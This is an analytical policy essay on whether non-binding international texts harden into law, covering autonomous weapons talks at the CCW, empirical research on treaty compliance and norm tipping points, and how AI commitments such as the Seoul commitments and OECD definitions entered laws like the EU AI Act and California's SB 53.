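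In 2023 the CCW narrowed the experts' task to writing elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The General Assembly's first resolution on the subject won 152 votes in December 2023, and 163 countries voted for another in October 2026, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) by Magnus Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group for international law.

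The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states, led by no great power, had proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, and Peru's ambassador had drafted a mandate to finish one by 2028. A clear majority supported the idea early in the week. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reconstructs how the wording then weakened:

1. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
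2. During Friday night, supporters of a treaty gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" as well as to those last words.
4. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

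The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia had argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

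Autonomous weapons are still not covered by a binding ban, even though most states favour a binding instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). That is about 67% of UN members, roughly the share that signed the mine ban in 1997 and twice the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected norms to tip. The two figures are not fully comparable, because telling a campaign group that one favours a treaty is easier than signing it. Still, if the number of supporters determined whether a norm spreads, this one should be spreading without much effort.

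Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a harder military argument to win than campaigners against mines did. The Red Cross could point to past conflicts in which mines had seldom mattered. Autonomous weapons are only starting to appear, so they have no such record, and the leading military powers expect them to matter a great deal. There has also been no disaster comparable to Chernobyl. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently are already in a few conflict zones, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that there has been no widespread rollout.

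There is little evidence that any army gave up a weapon because of the 2019 principles. Their most useful result may be the set of elements that the expert group adopted by consensus in September 2026. Løvold considers these elements heavily watered down, but the guidelines on nuclear accidents were also weak, and governments still used them as a starting text when an accident made a treaty urgent.

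### Did powerful opponents or the soft texts prevent a treaty?

These efforts may have failed because critical states refused to join, or because the non-binding text relieved the pressure for a binding one. The second explanation, unlike the first, implies that demand for a treaty should have fallen after governments adopted the non-binding text.

| Soft text | Years to December 2026 | Main opponents of a treaty | Resistance before the soft text | Demand for a treaty afterwards |
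| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Principles, 1992 | 34 | India and Malaysia, later India and the United States | Negotiators ruled out a convention in 1991 | Continued, from a changing group |
| Guiding Principles on business, 2011 | 15 | The United States and EU members | Governments set aside a tougher draft in 2004 | Grew, and led to formal talks from 2015 |
| Cyber norms, 2015 | 11 | The United States and its allies | They already opposed a treaty | Continued, mainly from Russia |
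| Principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | 7 | Russia and the United States | Both already opposed negotiating one | Grew to about 130 countries |

In every case, resistance to a binding agreement came before the non-binding text, so the text cannot have caused it. Governments wrote non-binding texts because they could not agree on binding ones. Demand for a treaty did not collapse afterwards, and on autonomous weapons it rose steeply.

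Opposition by critical states fits this record better but doesn't fully explain it, because the United States, Russia and China also stayed out of the mine ban. The difference was how supporters responded to disappointing talks. Canada invited governments to a separate process five months after the consensus talks on mines ended, and Norway did the same within three months of a similar outcome on cluster munitions. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons suffered a comparable defeat in December 2021 but were still working in the CCW five years later.

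States that wanted binding rules had a reason to stay in the existing forum. Much of the mine ban's benefit did not depend on the great powers joining, but a country that gives up autonomous weapons may be less safe if its enemy keeps them, so a treaty without Russia and the United States would be worth less. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. They could probably get a treaty that way, but it would not include the states most likely to build the weapons.

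The forest and cyber cases fit the explanation less well. On forests, the opponents and some of the supporters switched sides, but there was still no convention. On cyberspace, the critical states disagreed about what a treaty should be for. No single veto explains these outcomes, because the deeper obstacle in both cases was that the most influential governments wanted different rules.

A non-binding text could still prolong a refusal to accept binding rules, even if it did not cause that refusal. In *Hostage to Norms*, Dimitrov (2005) argues that governments sometimes design "decoy" institutions to pre-empt real rules. In Dimitrov's account, governments created the UN Forum on Forests as a hollow institution after talks failed, because a norm of environmental cooperation kept them from walking away. American diplomats also used a non-binding text to oppose a binding one when they cited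 the Guiding Principles as a reason not to negotiate a treaty on business.

This evidence shows motives more clearly than effects. The United States would almost certainly have opposed a business treaty even without the Guiding Principles, though it would have needed another argument. Opponents of a forest convention spent hours fighting over how to implement the Forest Principles, which they would hardly have done if they had seen the principles as a harmless way to relieve pressure. They probably feared that the principles might lead to something stronger.

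The German trial is better evidence that soft law can cause delay. The government could have proposed a due diligence law in 2016, but it chose a voluntary period instead and put off the question for four years. The trial also produced the survey that discredited voluntary compliance. The survey could do this because the government had set a deadline and a pass mark in advance and had said it might legislate if companies failed. Governments will hold a final review of the international forest arrangement in 2030, but they have not agreed to negotiate a convention if they miss their goals.

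## Statistical studies and experiments

Case histories can show how a non-binding text became law, but not how often that happens. Of the 12 texts compared here, eight led to treaties: the five on space, human rights, nuclear accidents, chemicals and bribery, the Copenhagen Document on minorities, and the declarations that came before the two weapons bans. The four on forests, cyberspace, business and autonomous weapons have not. The two-thirds rate should not be expected to hold for AI declarations, since most of the eight are on the list because a treaty followed.

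### How common is hardening?

Bradley and colleagues collected a less selective sample of US agreements. They coded more than 800 joint statements and 2,400 formal agreements by subject and wording, but do not say how many later became binding. The collection is also incomplete. The Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might qualify, but had handed over only several hundred by May 2023.

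Many of the agreements in the collection cover routine cooperation, but some come after a binding agreement. A Defense Department official described settling matters such as liability in a binding text, then adding particular programmes through non-binding annexes. In antitrust, the United States sought binding agreements when it was trying to export its own model of the law. Once that model had spread, the United States became more cautious about binding itself and reserved binding agreements for countries it already trusted.

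The rate at which non-binding texts become binding depends heavily on which texts are counted as candidates. If 30 of the 2,400 formal agreements later became binding, the rate would be about 1%. But if the sponsors of only 60 had ever wanted a binding rule, and those 60 included the 30, the rate among them would be 50%.

To calculate a useful rate, a researcher would have to:

- list all the texts in a field before finding out what became of them, and keep those whose sponsors said at the time that they wanted a binding rule;
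- compare texts of the same age;
- count treaties and domestic laws separately;
- check how often similar problems led to binding rules without a soft text.

Age matters because a young text has had little time to harden into law. If 50 texts are 20 years old, 50 are one year old, and ten of the older ones have hardened, the rate is 10% overall but 20% among the older texts. The last item on the list is the hardest to check, but it is the only one relevant to causation.

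None of the datasets discussed here gives such a rate, but they suggest that one based on twentieth-century texts would be too optimistic today, because governments now write fewer treaties. *When Structures Become Shackles* (Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters, 2014) counts between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but only 20 in the 2000s. It counts none for 2011 to 2013, which seems too low, because the UN adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013 and governments adopted a convention on mercury that October.

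The size of the decline in multilateral treaties depends on the source. French records show 206 multilateral treaties and related texts in the 1990s and 90 in the 2000s, while Dutch records show a smaller fall, from 619 to 587. Pauwelyn and colleagues attribute part of the slowdown to saturation, since many subjects already have a treaty, but that explanation would not apply to a new subject.

The International Law Commission's drafts come closer than most texts to a list of candidates for becoming treaties, since the Commission often writes them with that possibility in mind. Several became treaties between 1969 and 1986. When Pauwelyn and colleagues wrote in 2014, the latest such treaty was a 2004 convention on states' immunity from foreign courts, based on a 1991 draft. The General Assembly has since scheduled a conference for 2028 and 2029 to negotiate a treaty based on another draft,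 on crimes against humanity.

### Hardening and softening in the European Union

The European Union is convenient for studying hardening because the same institutions produce both soft and hard law. In *Ever more soft law?*, Cappellina and colleagues examined 5,175 EU acts from 2004 to 2019 in seven policy areas. Soft law outnumbered hard law, but the ratio stayed fairly stable. This is evidence against a general drift towards soft law in those areas, but it is little help in estimating how often individual texts harden, because new soft texts may have replaced those that became binding. In *Does Soft Law Trigger Differentiation and Disintegration?*, Terpan and Saurugger (2022) also point out that counting soft texts is much easier than measuring how much anyone uses them.

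Zhelyazkova and colleagues (2023), in *Legislating softly*, studied EU instruments adopted between 1967 and 2019 and found that soft law made up a larger share where governments' preferences differed more. But in areas with a record of poor compliance, past disagreement was followed by a smaller share of soft law. Governments that disagree may start with soft law because they cannot agree on more, then turn to binding rules when some of them ignore it. The first finding also makes it harder to interpret how often soft law hardens into binding law. If soft texts are most common on the most divisive subjects, few may harden even if adopting a soft text does not itself make binding law less likely.

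In *Explaining the transformations of law*, Saurugger and Terpan (2019) compared economic policy, migration and cybersecurity to find out what makes EU rules harden. They scored each crisis from 3 to 6, giving one or two points each for threat, surprise and urgency. They also looked at whether states had carried out the existing rules and whether EU institutions and large member states were pushing for harder ones.

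| Policy | Crisis score | Position of large member states | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget rules, 2002–05 | 3 | France and Germany resisted sanctions for their own deficits | Softer rules |
| Budget and banking rules, from 2009 | 6 | France and Germany agreed on a joint position | Harder rules |
| Cybersecurity, after attacks in 2007–08 | 4 | France in favour, Germany reluctant | Soft law at first, then directives in 2013 and 2016 |
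| Migration, from 2015 | 6 | France and Germany wanted to share responsibility for refugees, but central European states refused | Mostly soft law |

A severe crisis came before harder rules in economic policy but not in migration. Poor compliance was also followed by harder rules in some cases but not others. Ten states had failed to carry out a 2005 decision on attacks against computer systems, and the EU replaced it with a stronger directive. But when 17 states broke the rules on which country must handle an asylum claim, the EU responded with recommendations. Saurugger and Terpan conclude that hardening needs a broad consensus among governments, and that even all four factors together do not guarantee it.

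Four episodes are too few to separate the effects of four causes. The two scholars also chose policy areas where they knew the rules had changed, and they scored the crises already knowing the outcomes. Still, their result fits the case histories. The Chernobyl accident led to treaties within months because governments broadly agreed on a modest text, whereas the refugee crisis of 2015 divided them over who should bear the burden.

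Binding rules can also soften, as when a non-binding accord largely displaced a treaty rule in the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, for some twenty years. In July 1965 France began boycotting the Community's meetings, partly because the treaty would soon allow majority votes on more subjects. The dispute ended in January 1966 with the Luxembourg accord, under which governments would keep negotiating when a member said that its essential interests were at stake. The governments disagreed on what should happen if the talks failed. According to Terpan and Saurugger's *La crise comme productrice de normes* (2017), the accord nevertheless steered decisions towards consensus until the mid-1980s.

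### Do governments that commit behave better?

Most statistical research on whether commitments change governments' conduct concerns human rights treaties, which are binding but seldom enforced. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on subjects that included torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than she would otherwise have expected. One explanation she offered was that ratifying a treaty earns a government credit and so relieves the pressure on it to change, which critics also say of AI declarations.

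Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a more mixed conclusion in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), which covers repression from 1976 to 1999. Governments often ratified treaties for appearance's sake and went on abusing people, sometimes more than before. But countries with stronger links to international human rights organisations tended to improve, which suggests that monitoring may matter more than ratification.

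Both studies face the problem that governments decide for themselves whether to sign. Suppose a dictatorship falls, and the new government frees political prisoners and ratifies a treaty against torture in the same year. The treaty will seem to have worked even if the government would have freed the prisoners anyway. The same problem can also make a treaty look useless or harmful if abusive governments sign because they expect no consequences.

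Research on commitments to the International Monetary Fund shows how much selection can matter. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had formally promised the Fund not to restrict certain foreign payments were more likely to leave them unrestricted. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that most of these governments had been ready to comply before they signed. After adjusting for the reasons governments signed, she found that the promise itself did little to constrain them.

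The standard for measuring human rights may also have changed. Scholars usually score governments from the yearly reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. Christopher Fariss argues that these reports have become stricter and better informed, so a government that treats prisoners better than it did in 1980 may still get the same score. *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2018) adjusts for this and finds that countries that had ratified treaties had better records, not worse. This casts doubt on the most pessimistic findings but does not solve the problem of selection.

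Simmons's book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) gives the most useful account of when commitments work. She tried to correct for selection by using factors that affect whether a country ratifies a treaty but should not directly affect its conduct, such as how hard its constitution makes ratification. She found the clearest benefits in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships. People in stable democracies usually have less to gain from another treaty, and organising around one is too dangerous in stable dictatorships. Citizens of the countries in between have both a reason to demand their rights and some chance of success.

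Simmons's finding fits von Saal's view that the Final Act had its main effect inside the Soviet Union only after Gorbachev had begun to liberalise. But she studied treaties, and some of their benefits came through courts, which usually cannot enforce a non-binding text. Her evidence therefore supports the idea that citizens can organise around a promise more strongly than the idea that the promise needs no legal force.

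### Does shaming work?

Hafner-Burton tested shaming more directly in *Sticks and Stones* (2008), comparing criticism of abuses from campaigners, the media and the UN with governments' later conduct in 145 countries between 1975 and 2000. Criticized governments often improved political rights but kept using violence against their opponents, sometimes more than before. They may have lacked control over the police and soldiers responsible, or used violence to offset the effects of freer elections. East Germany similarly let more people emigrate in the 1980s while punishing many who asked to leave.

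The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. *The relational politics of shaming* (Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, 2018) examines the Universal Periodic Review, in which governments comment on one another's human rights records at the UN. Governments criticized their strategic partners more gently, but those partners were more likely to accept their criticism. So the governments with the most influence over a violator may be the least willing to use that influence.

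Criticism from a rival can strengthen the government it targets. Tingley and Tomz (2022), in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, summarise Terman's argument that citizens often see foreign condemnation as a threat to their country's status and rally behind their leaders. They also cite Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's warning that publicising violations can make them seem normal. Overall, they judge that research supports three possibilities: shaming can help, backfire or make no difference.

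The disagreement may arise partly because a count of critical statements omits what the critics offered in return, and such bargains mattered a great deal in the Helsinki case.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Experiments with small groups let scholars vary how many people support a change, which they cannot do with a past campaign such as the one against landmines. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, players paired off at random, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Each group soon settled on one name.

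The researchers then added confederates who persistently used a different name. In each of five trials, they compared a group in which this committed minority made up less than 25% with one in which it made up at least 25%. The smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21%, all failed, and by the last round an average of only 6% of the other players in their groups were using the new name. The larger minorities, the smallest of which was 25%, all won over most of the other players. In one trial, the successful minority had only one more confederate than the unsuccessful one.

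The experiment is good evidence that tipping points exist, and that a group can look immovable just before it changes. It is weaker evidence for a threshold of exactly 25%, since nobody tested a minority between 21% and 25%. Centola and colleagues do not expect the figure to be universal. In their mathematical model, the threshold rises with the number of past rounds that players remember.

The result resembles Finnemore and Sikkink's estimate that norms tip once about a third of states accept them, but the two figures measure different things. The confederates never gave up, whereas some of the states that had accepted a norm joined reluctantly and might leave. The game also had no equivalent of a critical state, because every player counted equally and met the others at random.

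The players' incentives also differed from those of governments. No player cared which name won, so each gained by switching to the new one once enough others used it. Drivers choosing a side of the road likewise benefit from doing what others do. But a government may gain more by refusing a ban on bribery or a useful weapon once all its rivals have accepted it.

To model resistance to change, Centola and colleagues gave simulated players a bias towards the old convention, and found that a committed minority needed to be only slightly larger to overturn it. But a preference for the familiar is a much weaker obstacle than the fear of losing a war, which may be why the leading military powers still refuse the binding rules on autonomous weapons that most states favour. The landmine ban looks more like the laboratory result, since most of its members gave up little by joining.

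### What happens when a government breaks a voluntary pledge?

The Paris climate agreement lets each country set its own non-binding emissions target. Tingley and Tomz, in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (2019), gave Americans hypothetical scenarios and asked whether they supported policies to reduce emissions. Support was much higher in scenarios where the United States had joined the agreement. A voluntary international commitment can therefore change what citizens want from their government, at least in a survey.

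In their study of shaming, Tingley and Tomz asked national samples of Americans to imagine that the country had joined the agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25%. They randomly varied whether the government kept its promise fully, partly or not at all, whether foreign countries criticised it, which countries did so, and how the government replied. Participants then said whether they approved of what the government had done. Because participants received versions at random, governments' choices about whether to sign could not distort the comparison.

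Foreign criticism increased support for keeping the promise, but mainly when the government had kept only part of it. It made little difference when the government had done nothing or had complied in full. The two scholars had expected this, reasoning that people already disapprove of a government that ignores its promise and think it unfair to criticise one that keeps it. They thought more people would be undecided about a government that had partly complied, so a critic could persuade them.

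When the government apologised and promised to do better, the criticism had less effect, but it still had some. Defiance did little to change people's minds. Democrats and independents were more receptive to foreign criticism than Republicans were.

Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries, which seems to conflict with Terman and Voeten's findings at the UN. But the studies measured different things. A government may accept an ally's recommendation to protect the relationship, a motive that a voter answering a survey doesn't have. The issue may also matter, since people may feel that every country has a right to complain about emissions that affect it.

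Every participant in the shaming experiment read about the same voluntary pledge, so the results cannot show whether criticism would have worked better if the pledge had been binding. Testing that would require giving some participants an otherwise identical binding pledge. But enforcement might matter more than legal force. Ausfelder, Eick and colleagues (2025) argue that people may follow soft law because it can include enforcement measures even though it has no legal force. A good experiment would therefore vary legal force and enforcement separately.

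Surveys also don't show whether people would act on the opinions they report. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested behavior in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they emailed more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries and asked for help setting up companies whose owners would stay anonymous. A non-binding standard from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, calls for checks on who owns a company, and many countries have written it into law.

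Reminding firms of the standard did not make them more likely to ask for identity documents, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra for secrecy made them less likely to ask. Asking could lose these firms a customer, whereas the Americans in the climate surveys could support a promise without giving anything up.

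## Which AI commitments have entered law so far

Like the standard on anonymous companies, parts of some AI texts have entered domestic law. Legislators have most often copied the definition of an AI system. Duties on companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have entered law more slowly, and their origins are harder to trace.

Three kinds of evidence help show whether a non-binding text contributed to a law: the law or its official commentary cites the text, the same people worked on both, and the text came first. None is enough alone, and even a citation may be only a courtesy.

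### The OECD's definition of an AI system

In May 2019 the OECD's members adopted a non-binding Recommendation on AI. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) calls it the first intergovernmental document on the subject. It defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. In January 2021 almost the same wording entered American federal law, in an act that organised government research on AI.

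The OECD revised the definition on 8 November 2023. An AI system is now one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can affect its surroundings, and its objectives may be implicit. The requirement to infer covers a spam filter that has learned from examples which messages to block, but excludes a payroll program that applies a formula written by an accountant.

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024, uses the OECD's revised definition of an AI system with only small changes. One of its recitals states that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations, though it does not name the OECD. The overlap in membership is stronger evidence of the OECD's influence, since 22 of the EU's 27 members belong to it. EU negotiators were also in their last month of talks on the Act when the OECD adopted the revision. But the European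 Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, so the revised definition can explain some of the Act's wording but not why the EU legislated.

The OECD definition's link to the Council of Europe's AI convention is better documented. According to the treaty's official commentary, the drafters took the definition from the OECD's November 2023 revision. The OECD also took part in the committee that prepared the treaty, according to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a very similar definition.

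Governments probably copy the definition so readily because they give up little by doing so, and because companies that sell in many countries prefer a single definition. But a definition determines only which products a law covers, and does not require their makers to do anything.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

The 2019 ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group are the best candidate for a non-binding text that supplied actual duties. Pasqua traces parts of the AI Act to them. A recital of the Act cites the guidelines by name and summarises their seven principles, which include human oversight and technical robustness. The Commission appointed the expert group and later drafted the Act, so there is continuity in the people as well as the texts.

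The timing weakens the case that the guidelines led to the law. The European Parliament asked the Commission for binding rules on robotics in February 2017, two years before the experts finished the guidelines. In July 2019, three months after they finished, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, promised AI legislation. Three months was too short for anyone to learn much from applying the guidelines. The guidelines gave the drafters a vocabulary and a list of concerns, but the political demand for a law predated them.

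### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in which it would:

- explain how it assesses severe risks from its models;
- set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without further safeguards;
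- describe the safeguards and what it would do if a model crossed a threshold;
- in the extreme case, not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below the thresholds.

On the same day, EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act. The Act already required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Seoul commitments therefore cannot be the source of those duties. They could still influence the details, which the Act left to a code of practice. The Act required the officials overseeing that code to take international approaches into account.

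Independent experts wrote the code, with comments from governments, campaigners and companies, some of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The final version appeared in July 2025. Its safety chapter calls for each company to have a framework with defined risk tiers and to proceed with a model only if the company finds the risks acceptable. These provisions, including the clause about not deploying, closely resemble the Seoul commitments.

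The code carries over the content of the Seoul commitments and is also voluntary, but it is backed by a statute. A company that signs it gets a recognised way to show that it meets the Act's binding duties, and one that refuses, as Meta did, has to show this by other means. From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

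In California, the order of events fits even less well with the theory that soft law leads to hard law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have required safety plans and prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's milder successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, and report critical incidents to the state. It does not forbid them to release a dangerous model. In its opening findings, the legislature noted that major developers had already made such frameworks a voluntary industry practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. This is clear evidence that lawmakers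 built on voluntary conduct. But that conduct began before the Seoul text, when Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The summit contributed by getting more companies to write one.

SB 53 also makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow the framework it wrote and published risks a state penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

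New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The Seoul commitments therefore influenced the act mostly indirectly, through California's law. The act was due to take effect in January 2027.

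| Soft text and later rule | Citation | Shared drafters | What came first | Likely contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD definition, EU AI Act | Indirect | Many of the same governments | The 2019 definition, but the Act's proposal came before the 2023 revision | Wording |
| OECD definition, Council of Europe convention | Explicit | The OECD took part in the preparations | The choice of a binding treaty | Wording |
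| EU ethics guidelines, EU AI Act | Explicit | The Commission appointed the experts and drafted the Act | A request for legislation | Principles |
| Seoul commitments, EU code of practice | General reference to international approaches | Some companies contributed to both | The Act's binding duties | Details of how to comply |
| Seoul commitments, California and New York laws | California refers to voluntary frameworks | Little evidence | A stricter California bill | Wider use of a practice that the laws made compulsory |

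In four of the five rows, somebody had proposed or chosen binding law before the relevant non-binding text existed. The non-binding texts made those laws easier to write, but there is little evidence that they created the demand for them.

### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe decided early to seek a binding treaty. Its preparatory committee surveyed existing ethical guidelines and concluded in December 2020 that a binding instrument would usefully complement them. In a second report that month, it recommended a new convention over another non-binding text or a revision of older treaties. When the committee consulted more than 200 participants in 2021, most supported the binding option, though some companies and technical experts worried that rigid rules would not keep up with the technology.

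Domestic law then influenced the treaty more than the reverse. The Council of Europe set up a negotiating committee in 2022, but by Hoxtell's account, European Commission officials deliberately slowed its work until they had a mandate from EU governments that November. They wanted to ensure the treaty would not conflict with the AI Act. Serious negotiations began in the spring of 2023. EU officials also knew that anyone who complied with the Act would satisfy the treaty, so they could accept a loose text in return for more signatures.

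In the United States, by contrast, Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and American negotiators did not want to commit to rules before it did. They pushed for a treaty about governments' own use of AI. The compromise binds governments directly but lets each party choose how to address the risks from private companies, and it exempts activities that protect national security. Campaigners had warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would be little more than a declaration of principles.

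The convention opened for signature in September 2024. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories were 15 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, plus the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. China had not signed.

Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (European Interest, 2026) reported that the European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe (BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*). The EU is not a member, so the convention still needs at least four more, including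 three from members. It takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if all four arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

Until then, the convention is not in force for anyone, including the EU. Signatories have only the general duty in treaty law not to defeat the purpose of a treaty they have signed. The delay is not yet unusual. The Council of Europe's convention on national minorities took three years to enter into force, but it needed twelve ratifications.

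Entry into force would change little inside the EU, which declared when it ratified the convention that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has promised only "other appropriate measures". The convention could matter more in a country that has no AI statute and would need to pass one to comply, but no such country has ratified it.

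### Commitments that governments and companies withdrew

The fastest shift from voluntary AI commitments to a binding rule was also one of the easiest to undo. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release and share information about the risks. Three months later President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report their safety tests to the government for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do so without Congress because Biden had created the rule by executive action, as was also the case with the measures that carried out the Iran deal.

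California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the same threshold as the federal order, 10²⁶ operations, so the figure still determines which companies a state law covers even though the order is no longer in force. Pasqua notes that a December 2025 executive order sought to restrict the states' authority over AI, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself.

Companies can also retreat from their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy the commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's organisers cited this decision among their reasons. The change is awkward for Anthropic because it had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not contain. It also exposes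 a weakness in California's SB 53, which had been in force since January. Because the law enforces a company's own promises, it cannot be much stricter than they are. It requires a developer to explain a change to its framework but does not stop the developer from weakening it.

The EU has retreated by proposing to delay parts of the AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The proposal left the duties on frontier models largely unchanged.

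Non-binding texts can also lose support without anyone revoking them. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through its Hiroshima process. Officials updated the reporting framework for that process in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention it in the texts they adopted a month later, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

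### Bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They would not override stronger state laws.

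| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

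The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. All three go well beyond the Seoul commitments, which left each company to judge its own models. If Congress passed any of them, it would be hard to describe the result as a non-binding text becoming law, because the main innovation, a regulator that can refuse permission, does not come from such a text.

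### The declarations of late 2026

Between 21 September and 4 December 2026, governments and companies produced at least five new voluntary texts. The first was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), led by Norway and Finland. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China.

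Two of the Call's three requests point toward binding rules. The first asks companies for safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Only a law could make such testing mandatory for all companies. The Call also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. An institution with those powers would probably need a treaty, but agreeing to "explore" one commits governments to very little, and the signatories set no date. The remaining request, for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, could stay voluntary indefinitely.

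The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as its first signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had signed the Call. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, but not Google or Meta.

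The declaration cites the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima process and the Call as groundwork, and it is more detailed than the Call. Developers commit to being able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories are more cautious about a mechanism for sharing reports of serious incidents, and say only that they see value in exploring whether one would help.

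Two clauses connect the commitments to law. One commits the signatories to strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. This reverses the usual relationship between soft and hard law, because the strength of the promise depends on rules that a national authority has adopted or will adopt. The clause requires nothing where no authority has set a standard, and where one has, the company may be legally bound anyway. It would add most in a country that recognises a standard without making it compulsory.

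In the other, policymakers recognise that legal frameworks need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. They do not promise any particular liability rule. One stated purpose is legal certainty for AI companies, which a government could provide by either limiting or extending their liability.

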